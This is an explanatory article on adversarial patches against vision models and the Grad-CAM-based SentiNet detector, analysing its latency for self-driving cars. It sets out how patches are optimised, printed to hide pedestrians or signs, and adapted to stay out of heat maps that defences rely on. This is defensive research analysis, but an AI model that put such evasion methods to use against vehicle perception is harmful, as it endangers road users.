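# Finding adversarial patches with Grad-CAM, and whether it is fast enough for self-driving cars

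## Adversarial patches, Grad-CAM and the cost of a heat map

An adversarial patch is a pattern, covering one region of an image, that an attacker has optimised to make a vision model give a wrong output. Anyone with a colour printer can print it as a sticker or poster and put it where a camera will see it. Earlier attacks on vision models changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice, whereas a patch is plainly visible and the attacker relies on nobody looking at the image. Self-driving cars are an obvious target, since a car that misreads a sign or misses a pedestrian may act on the mistake within seconds.

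Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, was developed to help explain what neural networks respond to. It produces a heat map, a coarse grid of numbers that measure how much each part of an image raised the model's score for a given class. If a patch caused the wrong answer, the map should be hottest over the patch, and a defence could then cover that region or test it separately. SentiNet, the best-known detector of this kind, needs about 2.5 seconds per image, while a driving system has roughly a tenth of a second. Much of the later research is on making this kind of detection faster.

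### How an attacker makes a patch

The recipe that most later attacks follow comes from a group at Google. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, paste a patch into a photograph, run an image classifier on the result, and see how much probability the classifier gives to the label they want. They then adjust the patch's pixels so as to raise that probability, leaving the network itself alone. Doing this on one photograph would yield a patch that works on that photograph. So they keep changing the photograph, and each time they put the patch at a random place, size and angle. In symbols, the attacker looks for the patch $p$ that gives the highest value of

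$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

where $x$ is a photograph from the training set, $l$ a location, $t$ a transformation such as a rotation or a change of scale, and $y^{*}$ the label the attacker wants. The operator $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it in, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the random draws. In words: find the patch that, on average over many scenes, positions and transformations, makes the log-probability of the chosen label as high as possible.

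In their survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) describe pasting a patch onto an image as a sum of two masked images. The attacked image is $(1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$, where $x$ is the original image, $m$ is a grid that holds 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, $\delta$ is the patch's pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

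Averaging over photographs makes the patch universal, so the attacker can make it once and use it in scenes never seen in training. In the Google demonstration, the VGG16 classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it labelled the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective than the patch. Brown and colleagues suggest that because a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, it learns to pick out the most salient, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. If they are right, this is also the best reason to expect Grad-CAM to find patches, because a class heat map highlights the regions that push up that class's score, and the patch is a small region that does this.

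Attackers often have no access to the network they want to fool, so they train the patch on substitutes, known as surrogates, and hope it also fools the target. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch against two object detectors together, adjusting the weight on each during training and varying lighting, angle and cropping. They then tested it on SSD, a third detector not used in training. SSD's mean average precision (mAP, the standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0 to 1) was 0.32 with the adversarial patch and 0.52 with a plain white one. The white patch is the baseline because anything stuck over an object reduces a detector's accuracy somewhat.

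### Wrong labels and missing objects

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while an object detector draws a box around each object and labels each box. A patch that fools a classifier may have no effect on a detector. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the Google toaster patch on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, which still recognised everything in the scene. Faster R-CNN evaluates about 20,000 candidate regions per image, far more than a patch made to change a single label can disrupt.

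Their own patch attacks the boxes and the labels together. The untargeted version maximises the detector's loss, the measure of error used in training, on the true boxes and labels. The targeted version minimises the loss on a false answer in which the patch is the only object in the picture. A targeted patch of 20 by 20 pixels in the corner of each image, designed to be labelled a television, cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 0.751 to about 0.01. Sharma and colleagues point out that the optimisation never kept the pixel values within the range of a real image, so nobody could have printed the patch.

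A hiding attack uses a patch to make a detector miss objects that are present. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch to hide people, on a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square. They attacked YOLOv2, one of a family of fast detectors that process an image in a single pass. For each candidate box, YOLOv2 outputs class scores and an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object). Thys and colleagues minimised the highest objectness score in the image, plus penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The patch reduced the share of people detected from 100% to 26%. (The 100% is true by construction, because the same detector had supplied the reference boxes.) A patch of random noise reduced it only to 87%. Minimising the "person" score instead of the objectness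 score reduced it only to 78% and tended to make the detector report some other class.

An adversarial patch can hide objects it doesn't touch. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) describes a patch that suppresses nearly every detection in the image, including those of objects far from it. This is a problem for any defence that looks for the patch on or around the object it hides.

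### Printed patches in front of real cars

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pinned an A4 sheet to the chest of a pedestrian who stood still, facing an approaching car. The car moved at about 7 km/h while a phone inside it filmed at 30 frames per second. With a blank sheet, the detector YOLOv4-tiny found the person reliably, at a confidence above 0.9. With the patch, it failed to detect the person from within 4 metres until contact, which lasted 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds. Three older patches hid the person for between 5 and 12 frames under the same conditions.

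Cao and colleagues also used a strict measure of success, counting a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlapped them at all. They did this because mAP can fall when the detector merely draws a box of the wrong size, and a car would still brake for a pedestrian who was only partly boxed. Still, they tested one small detector on phone footage at little more than walking pace, without a braking system, second sensor or tracking software that might have compensated for a missed detection.

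Complete commercial systems have held up much better, at least against older attacks on signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models and drove them past stop signs and 25 mph signs carrying patches meant to hide the signs from detectors. They rebuilt three published attacks, made each one using two surrogate detectors, and ran every combination three times. Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never did, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patches transferred to unfamiliar models.

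Wang and colleagues trace part of the difference to memory. They showed a sign to each car for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. In such a car, a hiding patch has to work at every moment when the camera might detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. A hiding patch that works 90% of the time would succeed on all 20 with probability $0.9^{20}$, about 12%. A fake sign that works only 10% of the time would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, about 88%.

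Memory cannot fully explain the results, though. The one car that forgot signs at once resisted all six attacks tried on it, and both successful attacks were against stop signs in a car that does remember them. The result also doesn't carry over directly to pedestrians, because they move and a car cannot usefully store their position for a minute. It does change what a defence must do. Recovering the sign in a single frame may be enough to defeat a patch that hides it, but missing a fake sign in a single frame may be too many misses, and a defence too slow to check every frame will miss some.

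### From a class score to a heat map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, and those in late layers to things like wheels or faces. Running the network from image to output is called a forward pass. A backward pass runs from the output back through the network and computes the gradient, which is how much a chosen output would change if each number inside the network changed slightly. Training uses both passes, but a network in everyday use needs only the forward pass, so computing gradients is extra work for a car's vision system.

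Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the network has detected whole parts of objects but still keeps track of where they are. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$, they give feature map $A^k$ the weight

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_u^k}$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in the map and $A_u^k$ is the value in cell $u$. The weight is thus the average gradient of the class score over that map. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

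$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Take a network with just two feature maps, each 2 by 2. In $A^1$ the top-left cell holds 4, in $A^2$ the bottom-right cell holds 2, and every other cell is 0. Suppose the gradients over the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, so that is its weight. Over the second map let every gradient be −1, which gives a weight of −1. Then

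$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & -2\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\; \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

and only the top-left cell survives. To get from a heat map to a region, Selvaraju and colleagues keep every point above 15% of the maximum, here $0.15 \times 2 = 0.3$. The result is a mask, a yes-or-no map that in this case marks the top-left quarter of the image. In a patch defence, that quarter is the suspect.

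ReLU set the bottom-right cell to 0 because what the network detected there counts against class $c$. Selvaraju and colleagues use ReLU because without it their maps sometimes highlight objects of other classes. But a hiding patch works by lowering scores, so if the patch were in the bottom-right corner and $c$ were "person", the heat map for "person" would leave it out. Reversing the sign of the weights would make the patch show up (the bottom-right cell would then hold 2 and the top-left 0), but the defender would have to know that a person was missing to compute that map. A patch that causes a wrong label doesn't have this problem, because the defender can compute the heat map for the wrong label.

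Heat maps are also coarse. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 gives a map of 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels overlaps at least four cells, and masking those four hides 1,024 pixels to cover a patch of 400. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czakja, 2025) uses a map of only 7 by 7 cells with DenseNet, another common classifier. On the same image, those cells would be 32 pixels wide. Software usually enlarges and smooths the map to match the image, which makes it look finer without adding information.

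Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well such a mask locates objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They drew a box around the largest region that survived the 15% threshold. The error rate was 56.5% when only the network's first guess counted. The classifier got the label wrong on 30.4% of the images, and on another 26.1% the label was right but the box was wrong. These were ordinary objects, and a patch that dominates the class score may well be easier to find.

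### What a heat map costs

Latency is the time from receiving a frame to having its result, and throughput is the number of frames processed per second. A computer that works on four frames side by side and takes 200 ms for each has a throughput of 20 frames per second, but each result still arrives 200 ms late. Latency is the measure that matters for braking, and the latency of the slowest few runs (the tail latency) matters more than the average.

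Grad-CAM takes little computation because it needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass, from the class score to the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that it typically takes a tenth of the computation needed by methods that cover up or crop parts of the image and classify it again each time. Timings on images of speed-limit signs in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) fit that estimate. Grad-CAM took 0.41 seconds per image on average, while the variants Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM took 4.18 and 4.11 seconds.

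Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, but they can take longer than methods that do, because they replace the backward pass with many forward passes. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, describes how each one works. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map in turn and runs the network again to measure how much of its confidence remains. A late layer often has hundreds of feature maps, so this takes hundreds of forward passes. Ablation-CAM removes the maps one at a time and measures how far the score drops, which takes about as much computation. Eigen-CAM, which also uses no gradients, avoids the repeated passes by computing the principal components of the feature maps, the directions in which they vary most. It doesn't take the class into account, so its map may fail to separate the features that drove the label from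 those that merely stood out.

Eigen-CAM was the slowest method on the speed-limit signs, at almost a minute and a half per image. SmoothGrad, which uses gradients, unlike Eigen-CAM, was nearly as slow because it repeats the backward pass on many noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Gradients? | Average time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | yes | 0.41 |
| Ablation-CAM | no | 4.11 |
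| Score-CAM | no | 4.18 |
| SmoothGrad | yes | 80.19 |
| Eigen-CAM | no | 88.97 |

Run times depend heavily on the network and the hardware, so the ratios are more informative than the seconds. Even so, Eigen-CAM was surprisingly slow, taking more than 200 times as long as Grad-CAM although it makes no repeated passes through the network. A likely reason is that the computation needed to find principal components grows steeply with the size of the feature maps, so the method can be very slow on a layer with a large grid even if it is fast on a 7-by-7 one.

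Some later methods are faster. Ablation-CAM++ removes feature maps in groups. ReciproCAM alters the feature maps inside the network instead of the image, and the review reports that it runs much faster than Score-CAM. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, Group-CAM, which merges similar feature maps before masking the image and so needs fewer forward passes than Score-CAM. Plain Grad-CAM is still the natural starting point for a defence that has to run in a car, but at 0.41 seconds even it would take four times the tenth of a second available, and the defence would still have to check whether the hot region was a patch or just a stop sign. A faster computer or a smaller network would shorten that time. SentiNet takes 2.5 seconds, about six times as long as Grad-CAM. The two figures come from different set-ups, but they suggest that most of SentiNet's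 time goes on something other than the heat map.

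## SentiNet, which finds patches with Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map has a hot region whether or not anyone has tampered with the scene, so a defence also needs a way to tell a patch from an ordinary object that strongly influences the classifier. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) relies on the fact that universal patches are made to work on many images. If a defender cuts such a patch out and pastes it onto other photographs, it should change their labels too. If the defender instead pastes a small stop sign into the corner of a picture of a dog, the classifier will usually still label the picture "dog".

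SentiNet tests a region's effect on the classifier rather than its appearance, so the defender needs no examples of attacks and doesn't have to retrain the network. The same test can also detect two attacks that tamper with the network itself. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds images with a chosen pattern to the training data, so the network learns to give a certain label whenever the pattern appears. A trojan attack achieves the same effect by altering the weights of a trained network.

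### Finding what else is in the image

SentiNet first classifies the whole image. Suppose the image shows a dog beside a toaster patch, and the classifier outputs "toaster". The Grad-CAM mask for "toaster" can cover ordinary objects as well as the patch, so SentiNet can't treat everything in the mask as the patch. Chou and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition network with a trojan trigger in the picture, where the region Grad-CAM highlighted covered both the trigger and the person's face. To remove the face or the dog from the mask, SentiNet also has to compute a mask for that object's class, so it must first identify the class. It can't use the classifier's output for this, because the patch or trigger has changed it.

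A patch covers only part of the image, though, so a crop that leaves it out may still get the right label. SentiNet gets its crops from selective search, a method that proposes regions likely to contain an object and uses no trained network. The method, described in *Selective Search for Object Recognition* (Uijlings, van de Sande and colleagues, 2013), first divides the image into many small regions, each ideally within a single object. It then merges the two most similar neighbouring regions, calculates how similar the new region is to each of its neighbours, and repeats until the whole image is one region. Every region formed along the way, large or small, gives one proposed box.

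They measure likeness in four ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the measures compare colours and textures, and another is higher when two regions fit snugly together, as when one fills a hole in the other. The fourth depends only on size:

$$s_{\text{size}}(r_i, r_j) = 1 - \frac{\text{size}(r_i) + \text{size}(r_j)}{\text{size}(\text{image})}$$

Two regions that cover 1% and 2% of the image score 0.97, while two that cover 30% and 40% score 0.30. This score makes small regions merge early. Without it, one growing region could absorb its neighbours one by one, and the method would propose large boxes only around that region.

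No single measure works on every picture. Colour can separate two cats whose fur has the same texture, but separating a chameleon from the leaves around it takes texture. Uijlings and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different measures, colour spaces and starting regions, and pool the boxes. With about 10,000 boxes per image, they found 99% of the objects in their test. A faster, less thorough setting, common in later work, gives about 2,000.

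SentiNet then classifies every proposed region. Running the network on each region separately would be slow. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) reports that the detector R-CNN, which works this way, takes 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor (GPU) to propose and process about 2,000 regions. SentiNet instead uses region-of-interest (ROI) pooling, a technique from the later detector Fast R-CNN. The convolutional layers process the whole image once, and the classifier then uses the part of the feature maps that corresponds to each region.

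The drawback of the shortcut is that the network computes those feature maps with the patch in view. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) reports that a 3 by 3 block of cells in VGG16's last feature map draws on an area of the image 228 pixels across. The frames in SentiNet's test video were only 224 pixels wide. The features of a region beside the patch may therefore carry some trace of it, and the region may get the wrong label even though its box excludes the patch.

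SentiNet discards the label it gave to the whole image and keeps the $k$ remaining labels with the highest confidence. Chou and colleagues recommend setting $k$ slightly above the number of classes in a typical image. ImageNet photographs contain about 1.5 classes, so they use $k = 2$.

### Cutting out the suspect

SentiNet now computes a Grad-CAM mask for "toaster", with the same 15% threshold that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and another for each of the two other classes. From the "toaster" mask it removes whatever the mask for the other class also marks. On a grid of 3 by 3 cells, with the patch at the top left and the dog at the bottom right, this might give

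$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{toaster}} \setminus \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

where a 1 marks a cell that belongs to the mask. Only the two cells over the patch remain. With two other classes there are up to three masks to test: the full "toaster" mask and two trimmed versions of it. Keeping the full one is a useful precaution. If one of the other classes is wrong and its mask happens to cover the patch, the subtraction deletes the patch from the trimmed version, but the full mask still contains it.

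### Pasting the suspect onto clean images

For each mask, SentiNet cuts out the region, pastes it onto 100 clean images and counts how many the classifier now labels "toaster". The count should be high for a patch and low for a small ordinary object, but a large ordinary object can also produce a high count. In a close-up of a real toaster, the mask may cover most of the picture, and pasting that region onto another photograph hides nearly everything in it. The classifier will then label the image "toaster" correctly, because a toaster is most of what it shows.

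So SentiNet runs a second test, with a region of the same shape that contains only random noise. If the noise leaves the classifier confident about most of the 100 images, the region is too small to have worked by covering things up. If confidence collapses, the region may have changed the labels merely by its size. In symbols, let $X$ be the set of clean images, $R$ the suspect region, $N$ the noise in the same shape, $y$ the label of the original image, and $x \oplus R$ the image $x$ with $R$ pasted on. The two results are

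$$F = \#\{x \in X : f(x \oplus R) = y\}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{conf}(x \oplus N)$$

where $f$ gives the classifier's label and $\mathrm{conf}$ its confidence. With invented numbers, a patch might give $F = 95$ and $C = 0.8$, a small stop sign $F = 3$ and $C = 0.85$, and the close-up of a toaster $F = 90$ and $C = 0.1$. Neither number is enough alone, since the close-up has nearly the same $F$ as the patch, and the stop sign nearly the same $C$.

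The defender still has to decide how high $F$ can be before an image counts as an attack. Chou and colleagues run the procedure on clean images in advance and plot $F$ against $C$ for each. They divide the range of $C$ into intervals, take the clean images with the highest $F$ in each interval, and fit a curve to those points. A few clean points will still lie above the curve, so they add a margin, which is the sum of those points' distances from the curve divided by the total number of clean images. SentiNet raises an alarm when a new image lies above the curve by more than the margin. They could have drawn a more precise boundary by including known attacks in the fit, but it might have worked only against those attacks.

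### How many patches it caught

In the main patch test, Chou and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' toaster patch and a VGG16 classifier trained on ImageNet. They placed the patch at random in 400 photographs, covering about a quarter of each. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 of them, and SentiNet detected 333 of those, or 98.5%. SentiNet also let through 95.3% of clean images. The other tests followed the same plan, and their detection rates are also percentages of the attacks that worked.

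| Network | Attack | Attacks that worked | Caught | Clean images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | one patch | 338 of 400 | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | two patches at once | 369 of 400 | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | printed patch on video | 541 of 541 | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| VGG16, faces | trojan trigger | 368 of 400 | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, stop signs | backdoor | 134 of 145 | 85.0% | 86.9% |

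Two patches in one picture did not confuse the heat map. In 97.4% of cases the mask had separate parts covering much of each.

The printed-patch test used video of a banana filmed from various angles, with and without the patch beside it. The undefended classifier got all 610 clean frames right and all 541 patched frames wrong. SentiNet did somewhat worse than on digital images, which isn't surprising, because it reused the settings and ImageNet test images from the digital test. All the frames show the same patch and banana, so they are weaker evidence about printed patches in general than 1,151 separate photographs would be.

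False alarms are a bigger problem than missed patches. At ten frames per second, wrongly flagging 4.8% of clean images would mean an alarm about every two seconds on a road with no patches, and the video's rate of 9.8% would mean about one every second. Chou and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote over every ten frames, which made SentiNet right throughout both parts of the video. Voting works best when the errors are scattered across frames, but a billboard that triggers a false alarm in one frame may well trigger more in the frames that follow.

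SentiNet did worst on the only test with road signs. The test used a Faster R-CNN detector that other researchers had backdoored to classify a stop sign as a warning sign whenever the sign carried a picture of a yellow flower. Chou and colleagues cropped 145 stop signs from a collection of road photographs and put the flower just below the word "stop". The network misclassified 134 of these signs, and SentiNet detected 114 of those. It also wrongly flagged 19 of the 145 clean signs.

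On the plot, the clean and attacked images were scattered across the boundary instead of forming two groups. The SentiNet paper attributes this to the heat map. In this network Grad-CAM works from a layer of only 12 by 12 cells, compared with 16 by 16 in the face-recognition network, so each cell covers 78% more of the image. A mask made of larger cells is more likely to include part of the stop sign along with the flower, which makes the pasted region less effective at getting the network to answer "warning sign". The region is also larger, so the noise version covers more of each test image and lowers $C$.

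This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only the size of the layer. The sticker also lay on top of the object, whereas the trojan trigger sat in a corner of the picture, and that alone would make the sticker harder to separate from the object. Either way, the result is worrying for self-driving cars, because patches on signs are among the most likely attacks.

All the patch tests used large patches. A quarter of the picture is far more than an A4 sheet on a pedestrian would fill in a car's camera image. Chou and colleagues examined much larger patches, which also cause trouble, and attackers who know how SentiNet works. They acknowledge that SentiNet may miss a patch made for one particular image, because it need not change the labels of other images. An attacker might well make such a patch for a stop sign at one junction.

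SentiNet's design does not cover hiding attacks, because it needs a wrong label $y$ both to compute the first mask and to count how many clean images switch to that label.

### Where the 2.5 seconds go

Chou and colleagues timed SentiNet with VGG16 on a Tesla K80, a data-centre GPU, except for selective search, which did not run on the GPU. Selective search took 2 seconds, Grad-CAM took 0.4 seconds, and running the test images through the network took 2.5 seconds, for a total of 4.9 seconds. However, they report a total of 2.5 seconds, because they attribute most of the time for the test images to overhead in their Python software. They replace the measured 2.5 seconds for that step with 0.1 seconds, the most they would expect from an efficient program. The well-known total of 2.5 seconds is therefore partly an estimate, and it equals the measured time for the test images only by coincidence.

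The estimate assumes that classifying a whole batch of images on a GPU takes no longer than classifying one. To see how much this matters, count the images. Each mask needs 100 images with the region pasted on and 100 with noise, and there are up to three masks:

$$3 \times (100 + 100) = 600$$

The expected 0.1 seconds comes from Justin Johnson's *cnn-benchmarks*, a set of timings for common networks. Johnson ran VGG16 on batches of 16 images, using several consumer GPUs but not a K80. With cuDNN, a library that speeds up neural networks on Nvidia hardware, each batch took between 41 and 112 milliseconds, but SentiNet may have 600 images to process.

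Larger batches do take longer. In Caffe2's *convnet_benchmarks.py*, another set of timings, a network called Inception took 22.8 milliseconds for 16 images, 38.0 for 32 and 67.2 for 64. Those three figures fit a straight line almost exactly:

$$t \approx 8 + 0.93\,n \ \text{milliseconds}$$

where $n$ is the number of images. The fixed part matters for very small batches, but beyond a few dozen images the time is nearly proportional to the number. At Johnson's rates, 600 images make 37.5 batches of 16, which would take between 1.5 and 4.2 seconds.

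| Step | Measured (s) | In the quoted total (s) | Estimated for 600 images (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective search | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Classifying test images | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.5–4.2 |
| Total | 4.9 | 2.5 | 3.9–6.6 |

The measured 2.5 seconds is within the estimated range. Some of that may be software overhead, but much of it could be the time needed to classify several hundred images. The breakdown also lists no time for classifying the regions that selective search proposes. Ren and colleagues timed a detection system that took 0.32 seconds to run VGG16 on 2,000 such regions, though on a different GPU and with larger images.

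Grad-CAM is the part of SentiNet most likely to have become faster. Piland and colleagues measured about 52 milliseconds for one Grad-CAM map in 2025, an eighth of SentiNet's figure, though in a different set-up. Three maps computed one after another would still take about 0.16 seconds, more than the whole time available for a frame.

If selective search took no time, the quoted total would fall to 0.5 seconds. That figure makes a faster version of SentiNet look feasible, but it too depends on the 0.1 seconds. Without selective search, there would be no other classes and therefore only one mask, so SentiNet would run 200 test images instead of 600. At Johnson's rates, those would take between 0.5 and 1.4 seconds, and adding Grad-CAM would bring the total to between 0.9 and 1.8 seconds.

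A defender could cut this time further by using fewer test images, though the count would be noisier. For a patch that changes the label of 90% of images, the standard error of the measured share is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / n}$, which is 3 percentage points with 100 images and 9.5 with 10. Since a strong patch changes far more labels than a small ordinary object does, ten images might be enough in clear cases. Testing ten images with the region and ten with noise would take about 0.05 to 0.14 seconds at the same rates.

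### Faster ways to propose regions

Chou and colleagues consider 2.5 seconds acceptable for face recognition but say that it "could be impractical" for autonomous driving. They attribute three quarters of the total to selective search, and other measurements suggest that their implementation was not unusually slow. *Cascaded Sparse Spatial Bins for Efficient and Effective Generic Object Detection* (2015) reports that selective search takes 10 seconds on the thorough setting and about 2.5 on the fast one. Ren and colleagues report an average of 1.5 seconds, with a range of 1 to 2 depending on the content of the image. That variation is a problem for a car, because a cluttered street could take much longer to process than an empty one.

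Neural networks can propose regions far more quickly. Ren and colleagues added a few small layers to a detector so that it could propose boxes from feature maps it had already computed. Proposing the boxes takes about 10 milliseconds per image. Chou and colleagues cite 20 milliseconds for YOLOv3, but they reject both options because an attacker who can fool one network can probably fool a second.

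Their evidence comes from *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), a study of ad blockers that recognise advertisements by sight. It showed that content in one part of a web page can make YOLOv3 draw a box around something elsewhere, because YOLOv3 uses the whole image to predict each box. Lee and Kolter's patch exploits the same property to suppress detections far away from it. An attacker who controlled the boxes could stop SentiNet from finding the dog, or lead it to a false class whose mask covers the patch. Selective search is harder to steer from a distance, because it merges regions by their own colours, textures and shapes.

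The objection is reasonable, but it may overstate the damage. SentiNet still tests the full mask for the predicted class, and that mask doesn't depend on the boxes the attacker induces. The attacker would also need a single printed patch that fools both the classifier and the proposal network from many angles, whereas the attacks on ad blockers changed the pixels of a web page directly.

Chou and colleagues also considered classifying crops taken at regular steps across the image (sliding windows). This saves time only if the windows are large and therefore few, but a large window is likely to contain several objects, so its label gives little information about any one of them.

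EdgeBoxes, a faster method that doesn't depend on a neural network, scores candidate boxes by the outlines inside them. It took 0.2 seconds per image in the comparison by Ren and colleagues. Fast R-CNN was almost equally accurate with either method, with an mAP of 0.586 for EdgeBoxes and 0.587 for selective search. Using EdgeBoxes instead of selective search in SentiNet would reduce the quoted total to 0.7 seconds, still about seven times the time a driving system has available.

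## Patches built to stay out of the heat map

SentiNet can test only what its mask contains. If the patch lies outside the mask, SentiNet cuts out and tests a harmless part of the picture instead. That part changes no labels, so the attack goes undetected. An adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works, would therefore try to keep the patch out of the heat map. With a copy of the network, the attacker can compute the same Grad-CAM map as the defender. Every step of that computation is differentiable, so the attacker can optimise the patch to keep the heat low where it lies as well as to cause a wrong label.

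The two objectives seem to conflict, because the patch has to raise the score of the wrong class and Grad-CAM should highlight whatever raised it. If Grad-CAM always did so, no patch could be both effective and hidden.

### Attempts to hide a patch from SentiNet

Chou and colleagues attacked their own defence in several ways. They could produce a heat map that looked identical to that of a patched photograph by adding noise to the whole image. But an attacker with a sticker controls only a small part of the image. When they confined the noise to one corner, the heat stayed close to it, and they could not make it appear in another corner.

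They also tried to lower the heat on the patch itself. Starting from a finished patch, they adjusted its pixels until Grad-CAM no longer picked it out, but the patch fooled the classifier less and less often as they did so. They then made new patches, optimizing from the start both to fool the classifier and to stay hidden, and varied the weight given to each goal. For each weighting they made 40 patches and put each one on 100 ImageNet photographs. They counted a patch as hidden if it overlapped the Grad-CAM region by less than half. The more weight they gave to hiding, the less often the patches fooled the classifier. At the best weighting, about 10% of attempts both fooled the classifier and stayed hidden.

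*Jujutsu* (2021), which describes another defence that finds patches with a gradient-based heat map, reports a similar trade-off. Universal patches covering 7% of the image succeeded 99% of the time against undefended networks. Patches trained to lower their own heat succeeded against the defence only 4.9% of the time, but they were trained on 200 images with 500 steps per image, compared with about 2,000 images and 1,000 steps for ordinary patches. Even with less training, one patch took about 18 days because the heat map had to be computed at every step. Some of the drop may therefore reflect weak training rather than a conflict between fooling the network and lowering the heat.

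An attacker who trains the network as well as designing the pattern has more freedom. *Februus* (2019), which describes a defence against trojans, tests such an attack on traffic signs. The training penalised the network for Grad-CAM heat on images that contained the trigger. A strong penalty reduced the network's accuracy and the trigger's success rate, and brought the network's average confidence below 20%, which could reveal the tampering. A weak penalty hardly affected the defence. The paper calls it an open challenge to mislead Grad-CAM by changing only the trigger while keeping it effective.

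### Patches that Grad-CAM does not highlight

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash had already done something similar in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018), using patches against networks that nobody had tampered with. They wanted to know whether Grad-CAM can be trusted as an explanation. If an attacker changes only the pixels in a patch, those pixels must have caused the wrong label, so a reliable heat map has to highlight them.

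Their patches were 64 pixels square, covered 8.2% of a 224-pixel-square image, and sat in the top-left corner, away from the main object. They made a separate patch for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with a target label picked at random. They measured how visible a patch was by the share of the map's total heat that fell on it. With the classifier VGG19, ordinary patches produced the target label almost every time and held 76.3% of the heat. Patches trained for both objectives produced the target label on 77.9% of images and held 6.8% of the heat.

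They repeated the test on two other classifiers and on GAIN, a version of VGG19 trained to produce more accurate heat maps. The GAIN tests used PASCAL VOC, a photo collection with 20 object classes. The last row below is the average for 20 universal patches, one for each class.

| Network | Patch made for | Target label, ordinary patch | Target label, hidden patch | Heat on ordinary patch | Heat on hidden patch |
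|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | one image | 99.98% | 77.9% | 76.3% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | one image | 100% | 90.3% | 61.9% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | one image | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71.3% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | one image | 94.3% | 94.7% | 37.9% | 3.2% |
| GAIN | many images | 98.8% | 93.6% | 69.6% | 0.9% |

Patches were even easier to hide when the attacker would accept any wrong label. On VGG19, these patches contained 2.6% of the heat, and the network kept its original label on only 0.05% of images. This matters for self-driving cars because one misreading of a stop sign may be as dangerous as another.

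Two of the ordinary universal patches stayed almost entirely out of the heat map, although they weren't trained to. The "bus" patch produced its label on 92.6% of images and had 0.0% of the heat, while the "potted plant" patch produced its label on 98.7% and had 1.1% of the heat.

### Why the two results differ

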